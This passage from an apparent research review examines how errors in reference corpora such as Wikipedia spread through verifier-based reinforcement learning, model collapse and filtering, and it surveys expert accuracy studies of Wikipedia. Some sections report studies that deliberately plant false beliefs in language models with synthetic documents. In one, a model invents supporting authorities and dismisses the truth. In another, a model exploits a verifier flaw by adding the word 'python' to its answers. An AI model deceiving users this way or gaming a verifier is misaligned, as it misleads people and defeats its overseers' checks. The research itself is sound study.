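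A model's existing habits can also outweigh the reward. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which random rewards, with a J of 0, raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on a mathematics benchmark by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Other model families gained little or got worse, and researchers still disagree about the cause. J is best read as the direction of the reward's push, which other forces may oppose. Training runs with deliberately wrong answers test how strong that push is. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats such answers as a more lasting problem than verifier errors, which engineers can often fix.

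### Training on the output of earlier models

A mistake that remains after one training run can reach the next model, because developers train new models partly on text that older models wrote. Sometimes they include this text deliberately, and sometimes it is mixed into the web pages they collect.

Early research on training models with generated text concerned the loss of information. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, defined model collapse as a process in which generated text pollutes the training data of later models until they misrepresent the original data. Rare items disappear first. If a fact appears in one of every 1,000 sentences and the next model learns from 1,000 sampled sentences, there is a 37% chance that the sample omits the fact, leaving later models with nothing to recover it from.

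Shumailov and colleagues trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on a collection of Wikipedia articles, then trained each new generation on text the previous one had generated. Later generations predicted real text less well and sometimes produced nonsense. The deterioration was minor when each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original text.

In these experiments, generated text mostly or entirely replaced the original. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared this with adding each generation's output to everything collected before. They trained language models with 9 to 125 million parameters on simple children's stories. Replacing the data made the models worse with every generation, while accumulating it kept their error steady or reduced it. They also proved that, for linear models, accumulation keeps the error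 below a fixed limit however many generations follow. But *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) reports that the final model still does worse than one trained only on real data.

Accumulation describes the web fairly well, since old pages often stay up beside new ones, but it describes an encyclopedia less well. When an editor rewrites a paragraph, the old wording remains in the article's history, but a snapshot of the current articles contains only the new version.

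Entrenchment also differs from collapse. A collapsing model loses variety and eventually coherence, so its developer is likely to notice. A model that has learned the wrong date of 1492 for one dukedom can still write varied and fluent text, so its developer is less likely to notice the error.

### Filtering the output before training

Developers often filter generated data before they train on it. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, calculated how good the filter has to be. In their theoretical setting, a model labels examples as one of two types and gets some of the labels wrong. A filter keeps each right label with probability φ and each wrong label with probability ψ, and a new model trains on what is left. With unlimited data, the new model becomes perfectly accurate if

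error rate of the labels < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

The trained model gets every example wrong once the share of wrong labels in the original data is high enough that more wrong labels than right ones pass the filter. If a filter keeps 90% of right labels and 30% of wrong ones, this threshold is 75%. When 70% of the original labels are wrong, 27 right labels still pass for every 21 wrong ones.

Feng and colleagues then trained a network on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that characterise a matrix. A second network, trained on 10 million of the first network's unfiltered answers, did worse than the first. With a perfect filter, accuracy nearly doubled.

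They also had Llama 2 write news summaries and compared ways of selecting the best ones. Llama 3 writes better summaries than Llama 2, but selecting with Llama 3 worked about as well as selecting at random. Letting Llama 2 select among its own summaries gave better results. A filter's usefulness therefore depends on how well it separates good from bad in the output of the particular generator, and a more capable model doesn't necessarily do this better.

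The 75% threshold depends on the new model learning one rule from all the examples, so that right labels anywhere in the data can outweigh wrong ones. It doesn't show that a corpus with 3% errors is harmless, because some facts, such as the date of a dukedom, don't follow from a rule of that kind. Correct dates for a thousand other titles do little to correct a wrong one. On a question where the reference is wrong, the filter keeps none of the right answers and all of the wrong ones, so the threshold for that question is zero. Filtering then has the same effect as the reward in Rad and colleagues' equation.

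### Convergence to the verifier's "knowledge center"

Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied the effect of a slightly wrong verifier over many rounds of training. In each round, the model generates data, the verifier discards some of it, and a new model trains only on the rest.

Their theory uses linear regression, in which a model predicts a number by multiplying each input by a coefficient and adding up the results. The verifier has its own set of coefficients, which Yi and colleagues call its "knowledge center". It accepts a generated data point if the point lies close enough to what those coefficients predict. Two properties describe it:

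- Bias is the distance between the verifier's coefficients and the true ones.
- Selectivity is how strict the verifier is. A more selective verifier accepts only points that lie closer to its own predictions.

In the early rounds, filtering can improve the model even if the verifier is biased. A model fitted to a small amount of real data has large random errors, and discarding its most extreme outputs reduces them. Training helps as long as this reduction exceeds the error the verifier's bias adds.

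In the long run the bias wins. Yi and colleagues proved a limit on the model's expected squared distance from the knowledge center after k rounds:

distance² ≤ ρ^(2k) × starting distance² + sampling noise

Here ρ is a constant between 0 and 1, so the effect of the starting point shrinks with every round. The sampling noise also disappears if the amount of accepted data keeps growing. The model then converges to the verifier's coefficients, including any errors in them.

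A simplified example with one number shows why a stricter filter doesn't change this. Suppose a river is 100 km long, but the verifier's figure is 97 km. The first model's estimates average 104 km, with a standard deviation of 5 km. Each new model's estimates have the same standard deviation, and their mean is that of the estimates the verifier accepted in the previous round.

| Round | Average if the verifier accepts 97 ± 10 km | Average if it accepts 97 ± 5 km |
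|---|---|---|
| Start | 104.0 | 104.0 |
| 1 | 101.7 | 98.9 |
| 2 | 100.4 | 97.5 |
| 3 | 99.5 | 97.2 |
| Long run | 97.0 | 97.0 |

As long as the average is above 97, the filter removes more high estimates than low ones, which brings the average down. At 97 it removes equal numbers from both sides, and the average stops moving. The stricter filter removes more estimates in each round, so the average reaches 97 sooner. Only correcting the verifier's figure would make the average settle at 100.

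In both columns, the estimate passes the true length as it falls. A developer who stopped training then would have an accurate model, but would need to know the river's real length to know when to stop.

Yi and colleagues confirmed the prediction in simulations of linear regression. Over 60 rounds with a biased verifier, the model converged to the verifier's coefficients instead of the true ones, and a more selective verifier made it converge faster. With an unbiased verifier, filtering kept the model improving and gave better results than unfiltered training.

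The researchers also trained an image generator on 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds on the most realistic 10% of its own images. A second network, the verifier, chose those images after being trained on up to 60,000 real ones. The best result scored 21.2 on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better. This was close to the 17.6 scored by a generator trained on all 60,000 real images. Without filtering, image quality got much worse. With weaker verifiers, it stopped improving early or declined after improving.

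In a third experiment, a language model with 135 million parameters wrote news summaries, and Yi and colleagues kept the 12.5% that shared the most words with summaries by professional journalists. The model improved for several rounds and then levelled off, while the unfiltered version hardly changed.

Only the simulations show a model settling on a known falsehood. The image experiment had no single true answer to measure bias against, and the summaries were checked against human-written references with no deliberately added errors. For language models, the evidence supports the early gains and the later plateau, but convergence to a verifier's factual errors remains a prediction. Yi and colleagues acknowledge that a complex domain such as language may not have one "true model".

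If the prediction carries over to a verifier that relies on an encyclopedia, the verifier's knowledge center is the encyclopedia's contents, including its errors. Gaps in the encyclopedia may matter too. According to *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (2026), a verifier with access to limited data selects output that reflects its "limited local prior" and misses the variety of the wider world.

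### An illustrative loop with outside correction

The verifier in this theory never changes, whereas encyclopedias change as editors correct mistakes and other people add new ones. A simple calculation shows how corrections and new mistakes might balance. Its values are invented, and it comes from none of the studies above.

Suppose AI tools rewrite part of an encyclopedia each year. The new text keeps any errors that were already there and adds some of its own, and a check catches most of the additions. Meanwhile, editors with independent sources correct a fixed share of all existing errors. The number of errors stops changing when the additions equal the corrections, at an error level of

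(AI text added × new-error rate × share missed by the check) ÷ outside correction rate

If the tools rewrite 20% of the text each year, 5% of the rewritten statements gain a new error, and the check misses 20% of those errors, the text gains two new errors per 1,000 statements each year (0.2 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.002). The share of statements with errors then settles at 2% if editors correct 10% of existing errors each year (0.002 ÷ 0.10), and at 10% if they correct only 2%.

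The correction has to come from outside the encyclopedia, because checking a claim against it will confirm any error it already contains. Models trained to agree with the encyclopedia could also make corrections less frequent. An editor who doubts the year 1492 in a table may ask such a model, mistake its agreement for independent confirmation, and leave the table unchanged.

If the correction rate suddenly fell from 10% to 2%, the error level would rise from 2% to only about 3.5% in the first ten years, and it would take about 34 years to reach 6%, halfway to 10%. Reviewers who check once a year might easily miss such a gradual rise.

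The result also depends heavily on the assumption that rewriting preserves old errors. If the AI text consisted of new articles that enlarged the encyclopedia by 20% a year, the old errors would make up a shrinking share of it, and the error level would settle at about 0.7% with the higher correction rate and 0.9% with the lower one.

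## Training experiments with wrong reference answers

Researchers have tested such predictions by deliberately putting wrong answers into an answer key and training models against it. Their results seem to conflict. In one experiment, a model learned almost normally with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, while in another, making 10% of the answers wrong did measurable harm. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and conclude that the structure of the errors matters more than their rate.

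The worst damage comes from errors that a policy can exploit on any question. In one of Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, the verifier wrongly accepted answers containing the word "python". The trained model solved 0.6% of problems, compared with 85.6% after training with a correct verifier. A policy can't exploit a wrong date in an encyclopedia on every question, so experiments with errors tied to particular questions are the closest comparison.

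### Reversed rewards

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems. For a random share of the questions, they reversed every reward, so that right answers earned 0 and wrong answers earned 1. The model's score on the 500 problems of MATH-500 began at about 5%. It peaked at 75.85% with correct rewards and at 72.02% with 40% of the questions reversed. With 50% reversed, the reward carried no information and training failed.

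A reversed reward reinforces every wrong answer, while a wrong reference answer reinforces only one. If the policy gives four different wrong answers to a problem, the reversed reward makes all four slightly more likely, and no single error dominates. The model also had little chance to memorise anything, because at 128 questions per step, the 150 steps that Lv and colleagues plotted cover at most about 19,000 of the 57,000 problems in their collection.

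In a second experiment, Lv and colleagues ignored the answers and rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to". Accuracy still peaked at 70.21%, before the model's reasoning grew so long that it ran out of room to answer. They infer that training mostly brings out reasoning skills the model already has. If so, a wrong reward does limited harm as long as it still encourages the model to work through the problem. But reasoning cannot supply a fact such as the date of a dukedom.

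Tolerance also varies between models. Gupta and Joshi report that Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards for 30% of the questions. J was still 0.4, a value at which Rad and colleagues predict only slower learning. Lv and colleagues attribute the collapse to weak reasoning, since the model lagged even with correct rewards. Experiments in *Mirage or Method?* (2025) likewise suggest that models tolerate noisy rewards best on tasks they already handle well.

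### Wrong answers from the model's own mistakes

Zhu and Kang, in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that real answer keys don't contain random reversals. They started from a set of wrong answers that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had given to mathematics problems. An earlier group had trained on this set and reported little harm. Zhu and Kang checked 20 of the supposedly wrong answers and found that eight were right. A fuller check, mostly by AI models, removed 16.4% of the set and left 12,769 problems with wrong answers.

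Training on wrong reference answers alone left the model 9.0 percentage points lower on MATH-500 than training on correct ones. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in the required box. Across five benchmarks, the average drop in score grew from 1.5 points when 10% of the answers were wrong to 9.8 points when all of them were.

The model received 149% more reward with the wrong answer key than with the correct one, because it already tended to give the wrong key's answers. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop". When they allowed several attempts at each problem, the share of problems the trained model solved was up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model's, so training had cut it off from some right answers it could reach before.

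Zhu and Kang also tested mistakes that people had made. They examined 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with the database queries that answer them, and found and corrected errors in 372. They then trained five models, with 32 to 685 billion parameters, separately on the original examples and the corrected ones. The models trained on the original examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower on a corrected benchmark. The experiment compares a real answer key with its corrected version, but the 62% error rate is extreme, and the benchmark measures how well the models write other queries, not whether they learned the particular mistakes.

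The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Lv and colleagues' model lost 3.8 points when rewards were reversed on 40% of questions. With 50% wrong answers, the five modified training algorithms that Zhu and Kang tried finished 3.1 to 7.3 points behind ordinary training on a correct key. The 3.8-point loss looks small beside the model's rise from 5% to 72%, whereas Zhu and Kang compare all their results with training on a correct key. Gupta and Joshi add that random reversals and a model's own mistakes affect training differently. Random reversals push the model in many directions and partly cancel out. A model's own mistakes probably share causes, such as a habit of misreading one type of problem, and rewarding them strengthens the habit.

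### Active and inactive labels

*Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* (Yang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of wrong label, where a label is the reference answer for one question. A wrong label is active if the policy sometimes gives that answer and inactive if it never does. The policy can be rewarded for the error only when the label is active.

To compare inactive and active labels, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 800 mathematics problems. The inactive labels were text that the model was very unlikely to write, and the active labels were wrong answers from the model's current attempts. The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. The model scored 24.8% on these before training.

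| Share of wrong labels | Accuracy, inactive labels | Accuracy, active labels |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5% | 38.2% |
| 30% | 38.7% | 37.0% |
| 50% | 36.1% | 35.5% |
| 70% | 36.8% | 35.0% |
| 90% | 36.2% | 21.7% |

Inactive labels also reduce accuracy because they waste training questions, and the two columns differ by less than two points when between 30% and 70% of labels are wrong. Only the active labels lowered the model's accuracy below its starting point. The gap was wider on three tests of science and general academic knowledge, where the scores were 57.2% and 49.1% at 50% wrong labels.

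Early in training, accuracy rose on both the mislabelled and the correctly labelled problems, and accuracy on the mislabelled ones fell behind only later. Shenzhi Yang and colleagues attribute this to the parameters that all the problems share, and use the early rise to correct suspect labels during training.

Scores on new problems can't show whether a model learned the wrong answers it was trained on. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (Rahman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on this. The researchers replaced part of the answer key with the model's most frequent wrong answers. They had kept only problems that the model solved at least once and at most 15 times in 16 attempts, so it could already reach the right answer to each one. On mathematics, a Llama model's training reward rose almost as fast with mostly wrong labels as with correct ones. The reward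 measured agreement with the key, so the model was learning to give wrong answers to problems it had sometimes solved, much as the theory predicts for a policy that initially answers 1515 and is trained on a table that lists 1492.

Wrong labels affected Qwen models less. In mathematics and science, the models kept improving on new problems when up to 70% of the training labels were wrong. On graph puzzles, which are rare in training text, their performance on new problems suffered once half the labels were wrong.

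### Why encyclopedia errors are probably active

Nobody appears to have measured how many of an encyclopedia's errors are active for a given model. Many probably are, because a model trained on text with a false date from Wikipedia, or from a website that copies Wikipedia, may sometimes produce that date.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) show in *Beyond Reasoning* that a reward can reinforce even answers that a model rarely gives. They trained three models to answer factual questions without written reasoning and tested them on facts that did not appear in training. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on Natural Questions, whose answers come from Wikipedia, rose from 30.2% to 46.4%. Training mainly increased the probability of answers that the model already gave occasionally.

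Wanli Yang and colleagues found that the most useful training questions were those whose right answer had not appeared in any of 128 attempts before training. These questions made up about 18% of the data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the full gain. This can happen because the reward makes a rare answer more frequent once it appears. An answer that a model gives once in 500 attempts has a 77% chance of being absent from 128 attempts, but a 55% chance of appearing at least once in 400. The experiments observed this with right answers, but the algorithm would reinforce a wrong answer in the key the same way.

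The argument is weaker for obscure errors. On SimpleQA, where the models started with 3.6% to 5.4% accuracy, the same training did not meaningfully improve their results, apparently because they hardly ever produced the rewarded answers. A model may be just as unlikely to produce a false date that appears in one table about a minor French title, and it cannot have read an error that an editor added after its training text was collected. Active errors are more likely to be ones that many pages repeat.

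### Documents that assert false facts

Models also learn falsehoods through ordinary text prediction, without a reward, and these can include falsehoods in AI-written pages. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested how deep this learning goes. For each of 24 false claims, they had a language model write 40,000 documents, including news articles and textbook passages, that treated the claim as true. They then trained Llama 3.3 70B on the documents for one claim at a time, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages.

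The trained models mostly reasoned from the false facts, except for the most absurd ones, even in tasks that didn't ask about them directly. One false fact was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, both of which depend on the temperature.

The beliefs also held up under questioning. When Slocum and colleagues told the models that they had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense, belief fell only slightly. In four-turn debates where a second model pointed out contradictions, the trained models often tried to persuade it of the false belief. Letting Qwen3-32B reason for longer made almost no difference. Beliefs that contradict basic science held up less well. A model trained to believe that gravity follows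 an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but recognised it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it.

A claim's plausibility to the model before training predicted much of the outcome, with an r² near 0.6 on most tests. This is a concern for encyclopedias because the errors that survive in them tend to be plausible. For example, a false claim that a dukedom was created in 1492 contradicts nothing that most readers know.

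The quantities are less alarming, because the false beliefs usually emerged only after 2,000 to 10,000 documents that all agreed with one another, many more than are likely to be written about a minor dukedom. Models trained on paraphrases of one text repeated the claim when asked directly, but applied it much less in related tasks than models trained on varied documents. Websites that copy a Wikipedia article are closer to the paraphrases, while AI-written articles, biographies and lesson plans with the same wrong year would be closer to the varied documents.

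In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tested a method that does not require new training for each false fact. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a statement of its false fact, and then gave the model a new false fact in its instructions. The model often presented the claim as its own knowledge, and in some answers invented supporting authorities and dismissed the truth as outdated. When a user said that authoritative sources disagreed, it backed down more often than models trained on documents about that one fact.

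A model can state a falsehood without fully adopting it. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sport. The trained model gave wrong answers when it replied in its own words, but still assigned the true answer a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. They also altered 12 facts from Wikipedia's portal on current events. Training examples built on a coherent story in which the false version was true displaced the model's original belief more fully than examples built on a bare instruction to assert it. Rewarding a model for giving one date provides no such story, so the model may still favour the true date, 1515, in a multiple-choice test even though it will answer 1492 when someone simply asks.

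In the same experiments, the model unexpectedly gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, and it did so more often the more strongly its training answers contradicted what it had already learned. The rate rose from 4% with mildly wrong mathematics to over 60% with the most absurd. Scattered errors from an encyclopedia are unlikely to have this effect, because most are believable and they would be mixed with many more correct answers.

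### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have trained a model on an encyclopedia-based reward and then checked its answers for specific errors from the encyclopedia. Ren and colleagues used Wikipedia in their reward but counted only how many answers were right, wrong or refused. Wanli Yang and colleagues trained on factual questions but did not add or trace wrong labels. *FARCA* (2026) presents a method that adjusts rewards for the reliability of each factual verdict, which addresses verifier errors more than false statements in the corpus.

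Most of the reinforcement learning evidence therefore comes from mathematics and code, and from a narrow set of models. Of the 46 studies in Gupta and Joshi's review that trained a policy, 44 used a Qwen model, and few trained a model with more than 32 billion parameters. Results from mathematics may be a poor guide to how models learn factual errors. A model can learn methods from correctly labelled problems that help it with mislabelled ones, so these experiments probably understate how thoroughly it would learn one false date. They probably overstate how much the error would harm its other answers, because a model that has the wrong year for one dukedom is no worse at recalling the others.

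## Expert reviews of accuracy in Wikipedia and other reference works

The harm a corpus-based reward can do depends partly on how many false statements the corpus contains. The obvious way to find out is to ask specialists to mark the mistakes in encyclopedia articles. Researchers have done this with Wikipedia for two decades, mostly to learn whether readers and students should trust it. Few of these reviews report the share of individual claims that are false, which a developer needs to know when building a reward.

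### The Nature comparison of 2005

The best-known review is *Internet encyclopaedias go head to head*, a news article by Jim Giles that the science journal Nature published in December 2005. The journal's reporters chose subjects from a broad range of sciences and sent specialists 50 pairs of entries, each with one from Wikipedia's website and one from Encyclopædia Britannica's. Each specialist read both entries on one subject without knowing which encyclopedia either came from. The reporters received 42 usable reviews.

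The specialists marked 162 factual errors, omissions and misleading statements in Wikipedia and 123 in Britannica, or 3.9 and 2.9 per entry. Each encyclopedia had only four serious errors, such as misinterpretations of important concepts. The worst pair of entries was on the chemist Dmitry Mendeleev, where the historian Michael Gordin found 19 errors in Wikipedia and eight in Britannica. That pair accounts for 11 of the 39 errors separating the two totals. Without it, the averages would be 3.5 and 2.8.

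### Britannica's objections

In March 2006 Encyclopædia Britannica published *Fatally Flawed*, which called the study worthless and asked for a full retraction. Nature (2006) refused in a short reply and later answered Britannica's objections one by one. Some of these objections matter more to a developer than to a reader choosing between two encyclopedias.

Britannica complained that some of the text Nature had reviewed did not come from its main encyclopedia. The entry on Dolly the sheep came from an old yearbook, and the one on ethanol from an edition for students. Nature replied that it was comparing two websites, and that a search of Britannica's site returned all of these publications. That is a fair answer, and a developer who copied the whole site as a reference corpus would get the same mixture.

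The complaint about excerpts is stronger. The lipid specialist saw only the 350-word introduction to a 6,000-word article and objected that it did not mention saturated and unsaturated fats. Nature said that it had compared summaries with summaries and had taken care not to count omissions of details that nobody would expect in a summary. But a fact missing from an introduction may appear later in the article, so this method can find false statements but can't establish what an encyclopedia leaves out. Nature had also joined parts of two Britannica articles on the aldol reaction, a way of linking carbon compounds. It conceded that the result may have confused the specialist, but said that two of the four inaccuracies were still errors of fact.

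Britannica also pointed out that nobody had checked the specialists' claims. One had "corrected" the name of the Italian town Crotone to Crotona, although Crotone is the modern spelling. Another wrote that the astrophysicist Subrahmanyan Chandrasekhar became an assistant professor in 1937. Britannica cited his Nobel biography as evidence that he was a research associate that year and became an assistant professor in 1938. Nature agreed that it had not checked the claims, but argued that the specialists didn't know which encyclopedia each text came from, so their mistakes would have affected both equally.

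This keeps the comparison fair, but the totals could still be wrong. Suppose the specialists wrongly marked 30 correct statements in each encyclopedia. The true totals would be 132 and 93. Wikipedia would still have 39 more errors than Britannica, but both encyclopedias would be more accurate than the published figures suggest. That wouldn't matter to someone choosing which encyclopedia to read, but it would mislead a developer who wants to know how often the reference is wrong.

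Many of the other disputed points were matters of judgement, such as whether an article on the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia should include the chemical equation. Nature observed that Britannica contested fewer than half of the 123 points. Even if Britannica was right about all of them, at least 62 inaccuracies would remain, or about 1.5 per entry. Subtracting the disputed points from Britannica's total alone would be unfair, because some of the 162 criticisms of Wikipedia were probably just as debatable.

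One of the errors concerned Mendeleev's place among his siblings. Wikipedia called him the 14th child and Britannica called him the 17th. Gordin, the specialist reviewer, counted Wikipedia's number as an error because he considered Mendeleev the 13th. Britannica said in its defence that scholars disagree about whether he was the 13th or the 14th surviving child, so Wikipedia may have been right. A training reward based on Wikipedia would have favoured "14th" and one based on Britannica "17th", both of which Gordin would have rejected.

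Finally, Britannica objected to Nature's statement that Wikipedia "comes close" to it, because Wikipedia had about a third more errors, roughly four per article to Britannica's three. For a reference corpus, this difference matters less than the number of errors in both encyclopedias.

### Later comparisons in history, medicine and other languages

Holman Rector (2008) reported accuracy as a percentage, which looks more useful to a developer than a count of errors per article. In *Comparison of Wikipedia and other encyclopedias for accuracy, breadth, and depth*, she compared nine of Wikipedia's historical entries with those in Britannica, *The Dictionary of American History* and *American National Biography Online*. She put Wikipedia's accuracy at 80%, compared with 95 to 96% for the other works. Eight of the nine Wikipedia entries contained inaccuracies, and at least two had major flaws.

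With only nine entries, two bad ones could account for the 80% average. Seven entries at 90% accuracy and two at 45% would produce it. Holman Rector warned against generalising from her paper alone. Her result is a reason to suspect that Wikipedia is less accurate on history than on science, but it doesn't show that a fifth of its historical claims are false.

A 2012 pilot study extended the comparison to other languages. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Seven years after Nature, pilot study compares Wikipedia favorably to other encyclopedias* (2012), the e-learning company Epic and Oxford University had two or three academics, all native speakers of the language concerned, assess each of 22 articles without knowing its source. They rated English Wikipedia above Britannica for accuracy and references, and Spanish Wikipedia did similarly well against Enciclonet. In Arabic they found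 no significant difference in accuracy between Wikipedia and two other encyclopedias.

The foundation runs Wikipedia and commissioned the study, but it said the sample was too small to generalise from. Later writers have been less careful. A 2023 paper, *A diachronic perspective on citation latency in Wikipedia articles on CRISPR/Cas-9*, describes the pilot as confirming Nature's finding, although 22 articles across three languages can't confirm much. The academics also gave scores, and a good accuracy score can't be converted into a share of false claims.

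Many such studies cover medicine, and their results conflict. *Can You Trust Dr. Wikipedia?*, from the McGill Office for Science and Society, contrasts two studies that each covered 100 drugs. A 2023 study rated nearly two-thirds of the articles on chemotherapy drugs as poor. A 2014 study compared articles on a different set of drugs with pharmacology textbooks and found excellent accuracy and fairly good completeness. The McGill office doubts that Wikipedia got so much worse between the two studies and attributes the difference to the choice of samples.

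The scoring probably contributed too. The chemotherapy articles scored poorly because they left out basic information, such as how patients take the drug and who should avoid it. A 2025 study of nine cancer drugs in Spanish Wikipedia, *Population interest in and adequacy of the information on the safety of antineoplastic agents in the Spanish edition of Wikipedia*, used a similar checklist. All nine articles explained what the drug was for and eight listed side effects, but none covered interactions with other drugs or use by patients with kidney failure. These omissions are serious for patients, but they don't make anything in the articles false.

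Omissions and false statements also affect a reward differently. If an article doesn't mention a drug's interactions, a true claim about them may earn no credit, but the reward does not favour a false one. If the article states a wrong dose, the reward can favour the wrong answer. Developers therefore need separate figures for the two, but most of these studies add them together or count only omissions.

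### Checking one statement at a time

The closest thing to a per-claim error rate comes from genetics. In *Language agents achieve superhuman synthesis of scientific knowledge*, Skarlinski, Cox and colleagues (2024) tested WikiCrow, their AI system for writing articles about human genes. They had it write articles on 240 genes that already had full Wikipedia articles, then shuffled 375 statements taken from the two sets. Experts graded each statement without knowing whether it came from Wikipedia or WikiCrow.

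The experts graded 169 valid statements from Wikipedia:

- 104 of them (61.5%) cited a source that supported them.
- 23 (13.6%) cited no source.
- 42 (24.9%) cited a source that did not support them.

Of the valid statements from WikiCrow, only 13.5% cited a source that did not support them.

The 24.9% measures how often statements failed a check against their cited sources, so it can include true statements with the wrong footnote. The Wikipedia editor Tilman Bayer explains in *Article-writing AI is less "prone to reasoning errors (or hallucinations)"* (2024), a review of the paper, that the graders had to decide whether a statement was "correct according to the literature that it cites". Skarlinski and colleagues went through the 42 statements themselves and attributed 16 to poor citation, usually because another source in the article probably did support the statement. The other 26 contradicted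 their sources, went beyond them or had no support in any of them.

Those 26 make up 15% of the valid statements. The figure shows how often a sentence in these articles does not follow from the research behind it. It is neither a minimum nor a maximum for the share of false claims, because some of the 26 may still be true and some of the other 143 may be false. A verifier that uses Wikipedia checks claims against the sentence rather than the research, so it would enforce an exaggerated finding as strictly as a sound one.

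The sample also left out the weakest articles. Only 3,639 of the 19,255 human protein-coding genes had full Wikipedia articles when the same group counted them in 2023. The rest had short, incomplete articles or none.

A statement can match its source and still be false because the source is wrong. *The Persistence of Retracted Papers on Wikipedia* (2025) tracked 845 problematic citations of retracted papers. Editors had removed 464 and noted the retraction in the text for 103 more, but 278, about a third, were still uncorrected. A sentence that cites a retracted paper may still be true, but it has lost its support, and a reward based on Wikipedia would not reflect that.

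Recent models make it easy to search long articles for errors. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles*, Bayer (2025) asked ChatGPT 5 to find an error in Wikipedia's featured article each day for 31 days, starting on 5 October 2025. Featured articles are those that Wikipedia editors have judged to be among the encyclopedia's best. ChatGPT proposed 56 errors. Bayer accepted 38 as real, and 28 of the 31 articles contained at least one of these.

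Even a low error rate per claim can put errors in 90% of articles, because long articles make many claims. If an article makes 300 claims and each has a 0.8% chance of being false, the article has a 91% chance of containing at least one error. Bayer's 38 errors average about 1.2 per article. The real number is probably higher, since ChatGPT is unlikely to have found every mistake, and one editor rather than a specialist in each subject decided which errors were real. Still, these were Wikipedia's most carefully reviewed articles, and nearly all contained a mistake that a verifier could enforce.

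### Systematic distortion of one subject

Averages are most useful when errors are random, but Grabowski and Klein (2023), in *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, describe errors that share a bias. The two historians compared 25 English Wikipedia articles on the Holocaust in Poland with published scholarship and read nearly 300 of the pages where editors discuss articles and settle disputes. They conclude that a small group of editors spent years promoting a nationalist account that plays down Polish antisemitism and exaggerates the extent to which Poles rescued Jews.

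Several of their examples are claims that a verifier could easily check:

- For 15 years, an article on a concentration camp in Warsaw said that the Germans had killed 200,000 non-Jewish Poles there in a giant gas chamber. No such killing took place.
- An article on the rescue of Jews put the number of non-Jewish Poles who died in the war at 3 million. Recent estimates are closer to 2 million. Grabowski and Klein trace the higher figure to a Polish security chief, who invented it in 1946 to put Polish losses on a level with Jewish ones.
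- The same article said that the Germans had executed thousands of Poles solely for saving Jews. Research from the 1980s and 1990s put the number near 800, and historians have since lowered it.
- It also said that the courier Jan Karski had carried a report by the army officer Witold Pilecki out of Poland. Karski left in the autumn of 1942, and Pilecki wrote the report in the summer of 1943.

The claim about thousands of executions had a citation to a 1989 book by Richard Lukas, which estimated "a few thousand to fifty thousand". A grader who checked only whether the source supported the sentence would have passed it. Judging whether the source is reliable requires knowledge of the field, and Grabowski and Klein report that experts have heavily criticised the book.

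The essay drew replies from editors it accused. Nathan TeBlunthuis assessed them in a research column by TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer (2023), *"Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the Holocaust" in Poland*. He found one notable inaccuracy in the essay. Grabowski and Klein had argued that Wikipedia relied too heavily on Lukas, partly on the grounds that few academics cite him, but their method had missed many academic citations of his work. Klein published new figures, which still supported the argument. TeBlunthuis also accepted that the essay had overlooked much useful work by the accused editors, including some that removed distortions. He judged the essay's possible errors minor compared with the evidence.

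In the comments below the review, another editor noted that the United States Holocaust Memorial Museum includes Lukas's book in a reading list. Others answered that a library's bibliography is not a recommendation. Most of these replies concern the editors' conduct and the standing of one author. They don't justify the false death toll in Warsaw or the impossible journey attributed to Pilecki's report, and a training reward would enforce such claims whatever the editors' motives.

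Wikipedia's procedures made correction harder. Administrators normally rule on editors' behavior and leave article content to the editors. According to TeBlunthuis, administrators repeatedly dismissed complaints about the distortions as disagreements over content. Editors who wanted to correct the articles had to explain a complicated history to non-specialists within short word limits, though explaining it took Grabowski and Klein most of 50 pages.

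*The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026) cites research showing that articles on contentious subjects tend to improve more when their editors hold strongly opposed views. Quality seems most at risk where one side is more persistent or the other is missing, which could happen more easily in a language edition with few editors.

There is little evidence on smaller editions, but what exists is consistent with this. The McGill office describes a comparison of Wikipedia's articles on diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in 19 languages. The English and German articles were of fair quality, and most of the others were poor. The office adds that other editions still cite sources that English-language editors have judged untrustworthy. Developers can therefore infer little from an error rate measured in English about a verifier that checks answers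 in another language.

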